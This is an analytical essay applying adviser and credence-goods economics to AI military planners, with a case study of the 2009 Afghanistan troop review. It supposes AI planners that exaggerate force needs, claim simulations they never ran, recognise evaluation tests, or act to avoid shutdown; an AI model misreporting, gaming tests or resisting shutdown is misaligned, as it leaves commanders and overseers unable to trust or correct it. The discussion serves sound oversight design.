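Two advisers are more useful when the decision has more than one dimension. Battaglini proved in 2002 that they can then reveal everything, provided their biases do not lie along the same line. Suppose one planner wants extra battalions only in the north, and the other only in the south. The commander asks the first what the south needs and the second what the north needs. Neither planner can use the answer to get the extra battalions it wants, so both may as well tell the truth. Honest mistakes don't destroy this equilibrium, because the commander never has to punish a disagreement.

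The biases need not be so neatly separated, but the more similar they are, the more a small error matters. Suppose one planner wants extra troops only in the north, while the other wants one extra in the south for every six extra in the north. The commander can ask the second planner for the northern need, N, and the first for the total 6N + S, where S is the southern need. Because that total is fixed, overstating the north by one battalion takes six from the south, so the second planner gains nothing from a small lie. But an honest error of half a battalion about the north puts the plan for the south off by three. If both planners want extra troops in the same proportions, no pair of questions works.

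Battaglini's construction also assumes that the forces on the two fronts can vary freely, which may not be true of a limited army. Wolitzky describes a later result by Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi that depends on such a limit. If a large need in the south rules out a large need in the north, the northern enthusiast will understate the southern need to leave room for the north. For limits with a smooth boundary, such as a circle, they prove that no fully honest equilibrium survives small errors. The planners could still give partly informative advice, but economists have done little work on how informative it could be.

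### Competition among misaligned planners

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies several AI systems that all try to influence one user. It assumes that some weighted average of the systems' objectives comes close to the user's, even if no single system shares her aims. The paper calls this condition market alignment. For example, a doctor might consult several medical models, each with an objective that favours good treatment but also the drugs of the company behind it. The preferences for different companies cancel out in the average, leaving only the objective of good treatment.

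Planners with opposite biases meet the condition exactly. If one planner's loss is (a − s − b)² and the other's is (a − s + b)², the average is (a − s)² + b², which is the commander's loss plus a constant that does not affect anyone's choice. The biases need not be equal in size. If one planner wants three battalions too many and the other wants one too few, their biases cancel when the second planner gets three times the weight of the first.

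Their first theorem is that she then does almost as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned system. They start the proof by supposing that she does much worse. Any one of the systems could switch to the rule a perfectly aligned system would use. She would then take the best action, whichever system switched, because she acts on what she learns regardless of who told her. In equilibrium, no system gains by switching, so the weighted average of their gains cannot be positive. But that average is nearly the same as her own gain, so she cannot have been doing much worse.

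If the best average misses her objective by at most ε, the theorem guarantees that she loses no more than 2ε compared with having an aligned system. The guarantee is strong for opposite biases, where ε is zero. It is worthless if the planners want 0.8 and 1.2 battalions too many. No average of these biases is below 0.8, so the guarantee allows an extra loss of about 0.3, while she would lose only 0.083 by ignoring both planners.

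The theorem assumes commitment rather than cheap talk. Collina and colleagues argue that fixing a model's weights commits it to a rule for responding, and that users learn this rule from the product's past responses. A commander would therefore need the planner's record to establish that the competition works. The theorem also requires that an aligned system could tell her enough to identify the best action, which is easier when she is choosing a force size than when she is choosing a campaign plan.

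In another version, the user evaluates every system and then deals only with the one that serves her best, which resembles military procurement. The guarantee no longer depends on what an aligned system could convey to her. It still requires that an average of the systems' aims be close to hers, and that the evaluation measure how much each system would actually help her.

### Copies and near-copies

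The easiest second planner to add is another copy of the first, but it fails nearly all these conditions. The two share the same bias, so no weighted average of them is closer to the commander's aims, and a commander deciding about two fronts has no difference in the direction of their biases to exploit. Copies also undermine an equilibrium in which neither planner gains by lying alone, because copies that receive the same data will tend to exaggerate by the same amount, and the commander will see two figures that agree.

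Planners from different developers could have the same weakness if their training went wrong in the same way. Suppose each of ten planners is independently as likely to want too many troops as too few. There is a 99.8 percent chance that at least one wants too many and at least one too few, which is what the averaging argument requires. Now suppose a shared training flaw makes planners want 1.2 battalions too many on average, and their individual biases vary independently around that figure in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. The chance that any of the ten wants too few troops is then about 1.3 percent.

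To test whether averaging helps, Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, representing the user, and under 100 rephrasings of it, representing imperfectly aligned systems. The best weighted average of the rephrasings' judgements matched the user's much better than any single rephrasing did. This test favoured averaging, because each rephrasing was an attempt to express the same intention. In a harder test using real people's answers to opinion polls, a mix of language models also came closer to those answers than any single model across a wide range of questions. Neither test included military judgements or a check for a flaw common to all the systems.

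Shared loyalty matters as much as shared bias. In the two-road example, suppose each planner is loyal with probability 75 percent and otherwise always lies. If two planners with independent loyalties agree, the commander can be 90 percent sure that they are right. If they are copies, she can be only 75 percent sure. Two independent planners still don't raise her success rate if she has to choose at once, because she can only guess when they disagree. If she has time, though, she can send scouts when they disagree. With three independent planners, she can follow the majority and be right 84 percent of the time.

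### A close adviser or an independent one

Even an honest second adviser can make the first one less truthful. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) model a leader who has some information of her own and can consult a loyal adviser with poorer information, a better-informed adviser with a larger bias, or both.

In the battalion example, suppose the commander and the planner each have a rough reading of the need, "large" or "small". The chance of a "large" reading is 70 percent for a need of seven battalions, 40 percent for a need of four, and so on. A loyal staff officer also has such a reading, but his is reversed one time in ten. When the commander consults only the planner, its report changes the force she sends by 2.5 battalions. The planner is truthful if its bias is at most half of that, or 1.25 battalions, because a lie would then overshoot the force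 it prefers by at least as much as the truth falls short. When she also listens to the officer, the planner's report changes the force by only about 2.2 battalions, so a lie overshoots by less and the limit on the bias falls to 1.1.

| Planner's bias (battalions) | Whom she should consult | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.1 | Both | 0.037 |
| 1.1 to 1.25 | Planner only | 0.042 |
| Above 1.25 | Officer only | 0.047 |

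At a bias of 1.2, she does better to leave out the loyal officer, as long as the planner's behaviour reflects that choice. If she consults both, the planner's report becomes worthless and her loss rises from 0.042 to 0.047. The table leaves out consultation costs and partly truthful reports. Migrow and colleagues include both and still find that, as bias rises, the leader can do better by first dropping the loyal adviser and then replacing the expert with him.

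They find a similar pattern when the loyal adviser's information is as accurate as the expert's but overlaps with what the leader already knows. A planner that works from the same intelligence reports as the commander's staff could have the same overlap, however loyal it is. They also consider a leader who is unsure whether the expert is more biased than the loyal adviser. As it becomes more likely that the expert is no more biased, she may go from consulting the expert alone to consulting both. A second planner from another developer, with separate sources of intelligence, is more likely to make different mistakes, but the commander may know even less about its bias than about the first's.

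## The repair-shop model applied to military plans

In a cheap-talk model, the adviser's bias is taken as given. Research on credence goods traces that bias to what an expert earns from each possible recommendation, and looks for arrangements that leave him no reason to mislead.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) presents a simple model that reproduces most of the earlier results on credence goods. The model describes sellers and buyers, so applying it to a military planner is an extrapolation.

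### A minor or a major problem

A buyer's car has either a minor problem or a major one. She knows the odds of each but not which one it has. A mechanic diagnoses the problem without error and then does either a cheap repair, which fixes only a minor problem, or an expensive one, which fixes either. Afterwards she sees only whether the car runs. It runs in three of the four possible cases. It doesn't run if a major problem got the cheap repair, and that is the only case in which she learns which repair she needed and which one she got.

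The mechanic can therefore undertreat or overtreat her. He can also overcharge, by doing the cheap repair and billing for the expensive one.

Suppose a mission needs either a light force of two battalions or a heavy force of six. The two cases are equally likely, and only the planner knows which is true. Victory is worth as much to the commander as the use of ten battalions elsewhere, and defeat is worth nothing. The table shows the value of each outcome to her, minus the battalions she used.

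| | Light force needed | Heavy force needed |
|---|---|---|
| Planner recommends two battalions | Victory, 8 | Defeat, −2 |
| Planner recommends six battalions | Victory, 4 | Victory, 4 |

She averages 6 with an honest planner, gets 4 if the planner always recommends the heavy force, and averages 3 if it always recommends the light one.

### Prices that make honesty costless

The same numbers are standard in laboratory versions of the repair shop, where a solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer and the two repairs cost the mechanic 2 and 6. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) work out what theory predicts when four experts compete for four buyers, then run the same market with language models. Each expert posts a whole-number price for each repair. A buyer who visits no expert gets 1.6, and an expert without customers gets nothing.

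Without safeguards, a mechanic earns most by always doing the cheap repair and billing for the expensive one. The cheap repair fails for every buyer with a major problem. It works half the time overall, so it is worth 5 on average. Buyers expect to get it and will pay at most 3, since a price of 4 would leave them with less than 1.6. Competition keeps the price at 3. Each buyer averages 2 and each mechanic earns 1, so the eight buyers and mechanics make 12 in total.

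Under verifiability, the buyer can see which repair the mechanic did, but not whether she needed it. He can no longer overcharge, but he will still choose whichever repair has the larger markup, the price minus his cost. If the markups are equal, he gains nothing from doing the wrong repair. Prices of 3 and 7 give him a markup of 1 on either repair. The buyer then pays 5 on average for a repair that always works, which leaves her with 5. Mechanics with unequal markups cannot match this. One who always did the expensive repair would have to charge 7, leaving her with 3, and one who always did the cheap repair would charge 3, leaving her with 2. Total income is 24, the most the market can produce.

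Under liability, the mechanic has to solve the problem. He does the cheap repair when it is enough, since the expensive one would cost him more, but he always bills for the expensive one. Buyers expect that too, so they look only at the higher price, which competition pushes down to 5. He earns 3 on a minor problem and loses 1 on a major one, for an average of 1. The buyer is again left with 5, and total income is still 24. Overcharging doesn't harm the buyer here, because the price already allows for it.

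Under verifiability alone, a small change in price can stop the mechanic from being honest. Suppose the cheap repair is priced at 3 and prices need not be whole numbers. If the expensive repair is priced at 6.90, the mechanic always does the cheap one and the buyer's average payoff is 2. At exactly 7, he is honest and her average payoff is 5. At 7.10, he always does the expensive one and she gets 2.90. If he is also liable, the cheap repair's markup only has to be at least as large as the expensive one's, so prices of 4 and 6, for example, keep him honest.

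### What the planner gains from each plan

A planner has no costs and charges no prices, so its closest equivalent to a markup is the reward its training or current objective gives it when the commander chooses one of its plans. Markups are equal when that reward is the same whichever plan she chooses.

Developers could easily break this condition by accident. Suppose they reward a planner each time an officer accepts its plan, and officers accept 90 percent of heavy plans but only 70 percent of light ones. The planner then earns more reward on average by proposing heavy plans, whatever the mission needs.

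If every plan earned the same reward, this bias would disappear, but the planner would also have no reason to choose the right plan. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an expert who gains nothing from lying is honest, and note that a slight feeling of guilt would have the same effect. Developers can't assume that a planner feels guilt, but they could add a small reward for choosing the right plan in simulated missions.

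A reward for victory works more like liability, because a light plan earns nothing when the mission needs a heavy one. If the planner knows which plan the mission needs, any deduction for a heavy plan that is smaller than the reward for victory keeps it honest. If it is unsure, the size of the deduction matters. Let P be the probability it assigns to the mission needing six battalions. The commander wants the heavy force when 4 is more than 10(1 − P) − 2, or when P is above 0.4. A planner that earns 1 for a victory and loses k for a heavy plan recommends six battalions when P is above k. The right deduction is therefore 0.4 of the reward for victory. With no deduction, the planner asks for six battalions whenever it sees any chance that the mission needs them.

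This analysis concerns the behaviour that the rewards encourage. Training can teach a system something else, as when an agent rewarded for reaching a coin learned to run to the right instead.

The company behind the planner has its own markups. In many countries the doctor who prescribes a drug may not sell it, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer explain as a way to prevent overtreatment. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that American doctors who acquired MRI scanners, and could bill for the scans themselves, then ordered many more scans. They also report that in India, where insurance agents earned commissions, researchers posing as customers found that as few as 5 percent of recommendations were suitable. An army might therefore hesitate to buy its planner from a firm that also sells the drones the planner could recommend.

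### What victory and defeat reveal

Verifiability is easy to achieve in a military setting, because the commander knows how many battalions she sent. Overcharging is therefore hardly possible, except for work that nobody counts. For example, a planner could claim to have simulated a thousand versions of an attack when it had run ten.

But she learns only which force she used. Drivers sometimes ask a mechanic for the old part, which proves that he replaced it. If they can judge the damage, they can also tell whether it needed replacing. If she wins with six battalions, she has no comparable evidence that she needed all six, although losing with two can show that the plan was too light.

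If the people who maintain a planner learn mainly from results, this asymmetry could bias it toward heavier forces. They would have a reason to make its plans heavier whenever a light force lost, but no victory would give them a reason to reverse the change. After enough campaigns, the planner might recommend the heavy force every time and have an excellent record.

Overtreatment can still show up in the pattern of a planner's recommendations. If half of all missions need only a light force, an honest planner has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of recommending the heavy one ten times in a row. Researchers have found signs of unnecessary surgery in a similar way. A Swiss study cited by Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's family member to have one of seven major operations. An army could compare the forces a planner recommends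 to commanders with and without expert staffs. But the missions in the two groups would have to be alike, and in a new war nobody knows what share of missions needs a heavy force.

### Liability for a system that cannot be punished

In the model, liability means that the mechanic cannot do the cheap repair when the car needs the expensive one. Courts approximate this restriction by penalizing experts for their failures, which works because experts have money and careers to lose. A planning system has neither, and the threat of shutting it down would restrain it only if it already acted to avoid being shut down. Developers would have good reason to worry about a system like that.

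The company that sells the planner could pay instead, for example by refunding its fee after a defeat. But if the company pays for defeats and not for battalions, it will prefer heavy plans, just as a planner scored only on victories would. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes the same incentive in medicine, where doctors who can't be sure of a diagnosis and can be sued for doing too little have a reason to do too much. To cancel this incentive in the battalion example, the contract would also have to charge the company for each heavy plan, at 40 percent of the penalty for a defeat.

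Defeats are also an unreliable sign of bad advice. Suppose even the right plan fails 20 percent of the time. Light plans then fail 20 percent of the time if the planner is honest, and 60 percent of the time if it always recommends the light force. The difference shows up over many missions, but after any single defeat the company could plausibly blame bad luck.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe a similar problem with repairs. A botched repair may hold for a while, so the mechanic's liability has to last for some time. During that time the car may break down for another reason, and an owner who expects full compensation may stop looking after it. Similarly, a commander might question a plan less carefully if someone else had agreed to take the blame, although she would not lose a battle just to be compensated.

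The commander is already answerable for the result. Holding her more strictly liable for defeats would give her a reason to add battalions, but it would not make the planner more honest.

In training, developers can penalise every plan that falls short of a known need, which is the closest they can come to the model's version of liability. In the field, a commander could refuse any force below a set minimum. If she can't tell the two kinds of mission apart, that minimum has to be six battalions, and the planner's advice adds nothing.

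### Where a battle differs from a repair

The repair-shop model assumes that the mechanic's choice of repair doesn't change what is wrong with the car, but a military plan can change the enemy's strength. An enemy who sees six battalions gathering opposite a weakly held town may reinforce it until six are really needed. The commander then gets a payoff of 4 instead of the 8 she would have got from a quick attack with two battalions. Captured records would later show a strong garrison, so even a historian might conclude that the planner had been right. The sight of six battalions might instead persuade the garrison to surrender. The extra four would then have been useful, whereas in the model a larger repair than the car needs never adds value.

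A failed repair leaves the buyer with a bill and a car no worse than before, whereas a defeat usually leaves an army worse off than if it had stayed put. If a defeat does harm equivalent to losing ten battalions, a planner that always recommends the light force gives the commander an average payoff of −2 instead of 3. The right deduction for a heavy plan drops from 0.4 of a victory to 0.2, because she should now send six battalions even when the risk is lower.

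A more basic difference is that planners don't post prices. Mechanics in the model end up with equal markups because buyers can work out their incentives from their posted prices and avoid those who would cheat. To do this, buyers must know what each repair costs the mechanic, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede is a very strong assumption. Without posted prices, a commander who would prefer a planner with equal rewards can't recognise one, so competition can't lead planners to equal rewards the way it leads mechanics to equal markups.

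An army may have approved only one planner, who then has no competition. In the model, a lack of competition alone does not make an expert dishonest. A single mechanic would also post prices with equal markups, 6 and 10, because buyers pay most for a repair they can trust. He would keep more of the gains, an average of 4, and leave the buyer 2. But if his customers differ in how likely they are to have a major problem, he may diagnose some carefully and sell the rest the expensive repair without a proper diagnosis.

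Experts may specialise when there are several of them and second opinions are cheap. Dulleck and Kerschbamer credit this result to the economist Asher Wolinsky, whose model assumes that experts are liable but buyers cannot see which repair they did. Some garages then offer only minor repairs. They have no reason to exaggerate a problem, because a customer who hears that hers is major will take the car elsewhere. An army could imitate this by limiting one planner to light operations and making it pass on the rest. That planner would gain nothing by overstating the need, but it might keep missions it ought to pass on. In Wolinsky's market, only liability prevents the garages from doing the same.

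Unlike the car owner, the commander can also act without asking anyone, by sending six battalions for a payoff of 4. She would therefore stop following a planner that she knew always recommended two battalions, since its advice gives her a payoff of only 3. Even a perfectly honest planner can add at most 2 to the payoff she would get alone.

### How human experts behaved

To test the theory, Dulleck and colleagues ran an experiment with 936 students, who earned 14 euros on average. They traded in groups of four sellers and four buyers for 16 rounds. In the basic version, each buyer was randomly paired with one seller per round and couldn't recognise him if they met again. The values and costs were the same as above, except that sellers also received 1.6 if they made no trade. Without safeguards, buyers should pay no more than 3, which would leave a seller with a profit of only 1. That is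 less than the 1.6 he gets for not trading, so the theory predicts no trade. With verifiability, liability or both, it predicts that everyone trades and every buyer gets the right treatment.

In the table, efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved, measured relative to what they would have received by staying out. The last column comes from a version in which buyers could choose among all four sellers by price.

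| Safeguard | Buyers who traded | Major problems undertreated | Efficiency | Efficiency with competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% | 13% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% | 34% |
| Liability | 82% | Not possible | 84% | 92% |
| Both | 82% | Not possible | 81% | 88% |

Liability worked much as predicted, but verifiability alone achieved nothing in the basic version. Without liability, buyers' average payoff was about 1, so they would have done better to stay out of the market. This is discouraging for the military case, because a commander who can count her battalions but can't hold anyone liable has verifiability without liability, as in the second row.

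Verifiability failed partly because sellers chose equal markups in only about 4 percent of cases. The most common prices were 6 and 8, which look fair because an honest seller and his buyer would then each earn 3 on average. But at those prices the seller makes 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one, so he earns more by undertreating.

Even with equal markups, sellers overtreated about 40 percent of minor problems. One possible reason is that some sellers dislike earning less than their customers. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller earns 2 whichever treatment he provides, but a buyer with a minor problem gets 6 from the cheap treatment and 2 from the expensive one. The seller can therefore make their incomes equal, at no cost to himself, by giving her a treatment she doesn't need. Dulleck and colleagues argue that preferences like this explain why verifiability failed. They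 also found that 27 percent of sellers provided the right treatment in every round, even with no safeguards.

A planner is unlikely to envy its commander, but the result matters for the equal-markup condition. When two plans earn the planner equal rewards, even a slight bias left over from training can determine which one it chooses. Equal rewards keep a planner honest only if it has no such bias or if something else favours the right answer.

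Competition lowered prices by about two units and brought more buyers into the market, but competing sellers still undertreated 73 percent of major problems when there were no safeguards. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds also did little for efficiency. In the basic version without safeguards, it raised the share of buyers who traded from 45 to 63 percent, but undertreatment stayed about the same.

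Liability succeeded partly because the software blocked any treatment that would not solve the buyer's problem, whereas a court has to establish after the fact what went wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence for making undertreatment impossible than for suing over it afterwards. It also gives little reason to expect planners to avoid needlessly heavy plans. Planners don't pay for battalions, while sellers in the basic version had to pay for the expensive treatment themselves and overtreated only 2 to 6 percent of minor problems.

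### Undercover customers

Overtreatment is far more common in real markets. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that when a patient with healthy teeth visited 180 Swiss dentists, 50 recommended treatment. In another study, about 45 percent of taxi drivers took at least a short detour, and 11 percent overcharged. In an American study, more than half of the repairs mechanics made during undercover visits were unnecessary.

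Computer repairs suit this method because researchers can create the fault themselves. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, bought 12 identical laptops and slightly loosened the memory modules in each, so that it beeped and would not start. A technician who opened the case would see the problem at once and could fix it by pushing the modules back in. Installing a new part was therefore overtreatment, and billing for one without installing it was overcharging. Helpers who did not know the purpose of the study took the laptops to repair shops in five German cities.

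The researchers varied what customers told each shop beforehand. Some customers said nothing about the cause. Others passed on a guess from the internet, which was either correct or named a more serious fault, or stated a price limit that matched one of these guesses. The correct guess and the low limit, 50 euros, barely reduced the average bill. The wrong guess raised it substantially, and the high limit more than doubled it. Since customers can't tell whether their guess is correct, Kerschbamer and colleagues conclude that revealing the guess is, on average, a costly mistake.

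A commander who tells the planner how many battalions she expects to need, or how many she could spare, may be making the same mistake. Dworczak and Smolin also advise her to keep her information from the planner, but because their adviser may be hostile. The German shops had a simple financial motive, and a planner would respond as they did only if its training had rewarded something similar.

In a second round of visits, shops with better online ratings charged less for the same repair, even though the reviews dealt mostly with friendliness and whether the computer worked afterwards. The pattern held for reviews that the rating site Yelp considered reliable and reversed for those it did not. Officers' opinions of a planner might give similar clues to its honesty. Those opinions could also mislead, since developers can train a planner to be agreeable without making it more accurate.

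An earlier experiment in Austria tested how repair shops behave when they hear that an insurer will pay. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that it found clear evidence of fraud, mostly bills for hours nobody had worked, along with some unnecessary new parts. Like a shop billing an insurer, a planner that requests battalions is using someone else's resources.

Overtreatment may come from habit as well as calculation. In a laboratory experiment, professional car mechanics provided more unnecessary services than other participants did, possibly because they followed habits from their trade. A planner trained mostly on missions that needed large forces could similarly propose too large a force for a small mission out of habit.

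An army could test for this as the researchers tested the shops, by giving the planner missions whose needs army staff already know and counting how often it asks for too much. But the planner might recognise the test, whereas the German repairers had no way of knowing that a researcher had loosened the memory.

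## Human advisers: the 2009 Afghanistan troop review

Presidents with human advisers face the same problem as the commander. In autumn 2009, Barack Obama had to decide how many more troops to send to Afghanistan. His generals knew far more about the war than he did, and they wanted a larger force than he had in mind. In the models' terms, the generals were the senders, Obama was the receiver, and the state was the number of extra troops the war needed.

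### From the assessment to the decision

General Stanley McChrystal took command in Afghanistan in June 2009. Defense Secretary Robert Gates had told him to spend 60 days assessing the war and then say what he needed. McChrystal's assessment of 30 August recommended counterinsurgency, a strategy that puts protecting the population first, and warned that the war effort would probably fail unless more troops arrived within a year. *Resourcing General McChrystal's Counterinsurgency Campaign* (Brand 2013) reports that he left out troop numbers because he feared readers would turn straight to them and skip the reasoning. On 25 September he told his superiors he needed about 43,000 troops on top of the roughly 68,000 Americans already there.

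The journalist Bob Woodward gives the fullest account of the meetings that followed in *Obama's Wars*, which he based largely on the memories and notes of people who had their own positions to defend. He rounds the troop request to 40,000. McChrystal showed the president three options on 9 October. Vice President Joe Biden doubted that counterinsurgency would work, and General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, worked out a smaller fourth option for him, with 10,000 special forces to hunt insurgents and 10,000 trainers for the Afghan army and police.

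| Option | Extra troops | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Trainers and support units | 10,000–11,000 | On McChrystal's list |
| Special forces and trainers (the "hybrid") | 20,000 | Not on his list; Obama ordered the Pentagon to present it |
| Four combat brigades and support units | 40,000–43,000 | McChrystal's recommendation |
| Eight combat brigades and support units | 85,000 | On McChrystal's list |
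| Final decision | 30,000 | Obama announced it on 1 December |

On 26 October Obama complained to Gates and Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, "We have 40,000 and nothing," and asked why 15,000 to 20,000 wouldn't be enough to reverse the Taliban's momentum. By 11 November he had four options, ranging from fewer than 10,000 troops to 40,000, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Obama, war council to review Afghanistan troop options*. He was still unhappy, and HuffPost reports that he later told aides the military had been "really cooking this thing in the direction they wanted". The 30,000 troops came with a date for starting to bring them home, July 2011, which Sapolsky (2010), in *Obama's War*, treats as part of a contradictory policy.

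### Coarse options and a fixed request

McChrystal gave the president all three options at once, whereas a partition describes the different messages an adviser would send in different situations. His options do resemble a partition in that they were far apart and the gaps grew with the numbers. Under the formula for a planner with a known bias, a bias of 4,000 troops would produce ranges centred on his figures of 11,000, 40,000 and 85,000, but the formula fits any three numbers with widening gaps.

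The speed of deployment is a simpler explanation for the gaps. According to Brand, the planners started from the US Army's rule of thumb of 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For 24 million Afghans that meant 480,000, and the Afghan and foreign forces together had about 200,000. The planners couldn't close this shortfall because Afghanistan's roads and bases could absorb only about one new brigade every three months, or roughly four a year. The request for four brigades therefore reflected this limit more than the size of the need. A general who thought the war needed 50,000 more troops and one who thought it needed 200,000 could both have made the same request.

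Habit may also have contributed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Mending the Broken Dialogue* describes a persistent mismatch in which civilians expect several rough options quickly, while the services train officers to work out one plan in detail and recommend it.

A message carries information only if the sender would have said something different in a different situation, and McChrystal's request hardly changed when the proposed mission did. On 8 October Clinton asked whether he could manage with fewer troops if the goal was only to weaken the Taliban. He said no. The next day he conceded that a different mission would need different resources, but he showed the same three options. James Jones, the national security adviser, joked to Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that the military would ask for 40,000 troops to guard two huts. Mullen laughed but kept to the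 figure. An adviser who always wants more troops would behave this way, but so might a sincere one who thought that even the reduced mission needed more troops than could arrive in a year.

### Expecting a discount

Both sides acted as if the president would cut the request. Jones drafted but never sent a compromise in which only two of McChrystal's four brigades would be American. Senator Lindsey Graham advised General David Petraeus, McChrystal's superior, to choose a minimum and defend it, but leave some leeway above it. According to Woodward, Petraeus told Graham that the war needed 40,000 more troops but that his own "failsafe" was probably 30,000.

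That looks like padding, although a general can honestly prefer 40,000 and think that 30,000 would be enough at a higher risk. But McChrystal's planners used the lowest estimate of the Afghan population, from a range of 24 to 33 million, partly so that nobody could accuse them of inflating the need. Their ideal total was 80,000 lower than it would have been with an estimate of 28 million. However, the slow rate of deployment already limited the request to about four brigades, so the lower estimate probably didn't reduce it.

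The 85,000 option is harder to interpret. Woodward writes that it was "apparently" an overshoot to make 40,000 more appealing. In Brand's account, Petraeus proposed it because the planners had been calling four brigades "fully resourced" when, by their own calculations, they needed far more. Hardly any of them thought the president would agree to eight brigades.

### Who wrote the menu

Mullen refused to let the hybrid option leave the Pentagon. A chairman of the Joint Chiefs has no formal authority to decide how many troops go to war, but he could have had much of the real authority by controlling the list of options.

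Under the squared-error loss from the battalion example, a president who can choose only between 40,000 troops and none will send 40,000 whenever he thinks the war needs more than 20,000. If he can also choose 20,000, he will send 40,000 only if he thinks the war needs more than 30,000. Leaving out the hybrid option of 20,000 would therefore have secured the larger force if his estimate was between 20,000 and 30,000, without anyone lying. Adding the 85,000 option would make no difference to such a president unless he thought the war needed more than 62,500. It could work as a decoy only on someone who judges each troop number by comparison with the others offered.

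The attempt failed because Obama heard about the hybrid from Biden and ordered Gates and Mullen to present it. His formal authority was useful once he knew what to ask for. The troop number he finally chose had not been on McChrystal's list either.

### A need that nobody could establish

In mid-October the Pentagon held a war game to compare the 40,000-troop option with the hybrid. General Douglas Lute, who worked on the war at the White House, wanted his colleagues to stay away because he was sure the result would favour 40,000. Petraeus said he knew of no way to simulate a counterinsurgency. After the game, Cartwright still thought the hybrid was viable, while Mullen and Petraeus still rejected it.

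Evidence from the war was just as ambiguous. Clinton pointed out that the number of troops around Kandahar had risen from 800 to 8,000 in a few years, yet the top American civilian there could enter the city only in an armoured vehicle. When she asked why the city was out of control, Mullen answered that this was why McChrystal needed more troops. Her facts were equally consistent with his explanation and with the possibility that more troops wouldn't help.

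The outcome did not show whether 30,000 reinforcements was the right number. In 2013, Brand credited them with halting the Taliban's advance and thought the situation would probably have been far worse without them. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, after almost all American troops had left. That defeat could mean that 30,000 was too few, that the troops left too soon, or that no number would have worked. As with a repair that may have been unnecessary, no one can observe what would have happened otherwise, in this case with 20,000.

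### Different beliefs or different interests

In the models, the adviser and the decision-maker disagree because their interests differ, so they would still disagree if both knew exactly what the war needed. But people who want the same thing can also disagree because they read the evidence differently, and they would agree if they learned the truth.

There is a good case that the generals believed what they said. McChrystal told Brand that he and his deputy, General David Rodriguez, had arrived expecting to need no more troops, and that they changed their minds because of the analysis. Two of the main planners described similar doubts at the start. The regional commanders' own estimates came to about 45,000 troops, while the calculation from population ratios gave about 40,000. Senior officers also disagreed among themselves. Besides Cartwright, Karl Eikenberry, the ambassador to Afghanistan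 and a retired general who had commanded there, told the president that counterinsurgency was too ambitious. If a shared military interest had determined the advice, these men should have supported the request too.

The evidence for sincerity has weaknesses. It comes mostly from interviews with the people who made the request, and Brand, the command's historian, admired their work. He also reports that the planners' risk model rated a force of about this size as high risk, but the final recommendation rated it as medium risk on the basis of other judgments. Sincerity about the number also does not explain why Mullen tried to keep a rival option from the president.

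The final figure of 30,000 fits both readings. If Obama thought the war needed 20,000 more troops and regarded the generals' 40,000 as an honest estimate, as reliable as his own, he would have averaged the two and settled on 30,000. He would have reached the same figure if he thought the generals knew the true need and had added 10,000 to it. Subtracting the fourth brigade, which Gates and Clinton had both suggested holding back, from the generals' 40,000 also leaves 30,000.

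If the advisers' beliefs differ from the decision-maker's, she can ask for their evidence, test their assumptions and perhaps change her own mind. If their interests differ from hers, she needs to discount their requests, cap them or find another adviser. But an adviser with sincere beliefs may still not report them candidly. A general who is certain that the war needs 40,000 troops, and expects the president to cut a quarter from any request, has a reason to ask for 53,000 even if he and the president want the same outcome.

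Interests can also shape beliefs. Peter Feaver and Richard Kohn wrote in a 2021 article that officers may sincerely believe what is good for their service or command is good for the country. Such an officer would pass any test of honesty but still recommend more than the country needs.

### Leaks and the cost of refusing

By October 2009 the advice about Afghanistan had political consequences for everyone involved. Somebody had leaked McChrystal's assessment to Woodward, and the *Washington Post* published the story on 21 September. On 1 October, after McChrystal gave a speech in London, an audience member asked him whether he could support a strategy limited to counterterrorism, the approach associated with Biden. "The short answer is: No," he replied. Obama told Mullen and Gates that the remark had put him in a box. Leon Panetta, the CIA director, told colleagues that no Democratic president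 could go against military advice, especially if he had asked for it.

Malis (2024) models this connection between private and public advice in *Foreign Policy Appointments*. An adviser in his model influences the leader partly through what she knows and partly through the threat of criticising him in public if he ignores her. Each source of influence affects how well the other works. He also finds that, across 58 countries between 1963 and 2021, leaders from dovish parties were more than twice as likely as those from hawkish parties to choose defence and foreign ministers who were independent or from another party. Obama's decision to keep Gates, who had served under George W. Bush, fits that pattern.

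The advice was therefore not cheap talk in the strict sense. But a penalty makes advice more believable only if it is larger for a false claim than for a true one, as Kartik's penalty for lying is. Rejecting a public request for 40,000 troops would have done about the same political damage whether the war needed 40,000 or 20,000, so publicity made the request harder to refuse but not more accurate.

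The officers also ran risks. Jones called the London remark a firing offence. A general who knowingly takes that risk shows how strongly he feels, but McChrystal apparently took it by accident. He told Petraeus that he had "screwed this up". The source of the leak remained unknown, and McChrystal had tried hard to prevent leaks. Members of his planning team signed nondisclosure agreements, and the troop request went out in five printed copies with small differences in wording, so that a leak could be traced to its source. The secrecy also kept outside experts from checking most of the team's work until late in the process.

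### Officers as agents

Political scientists often analyse relations between civilian leaders and the military as a principal–agent problem. Feaver's *Armed Servants*, the standard treatment, examines how closely civilians should monitor officers who know more about war than they do. In the 2021 article, Feaver and Kohn stress that officers are the agents, however expert, because voters choose the civilians. Civilians have "a right to be wrong", which includes the right to see workable versions of options that the military dislikes. By that standard, Mullen was wrong to hold back the hybrid, even if his doubts about it were justified.

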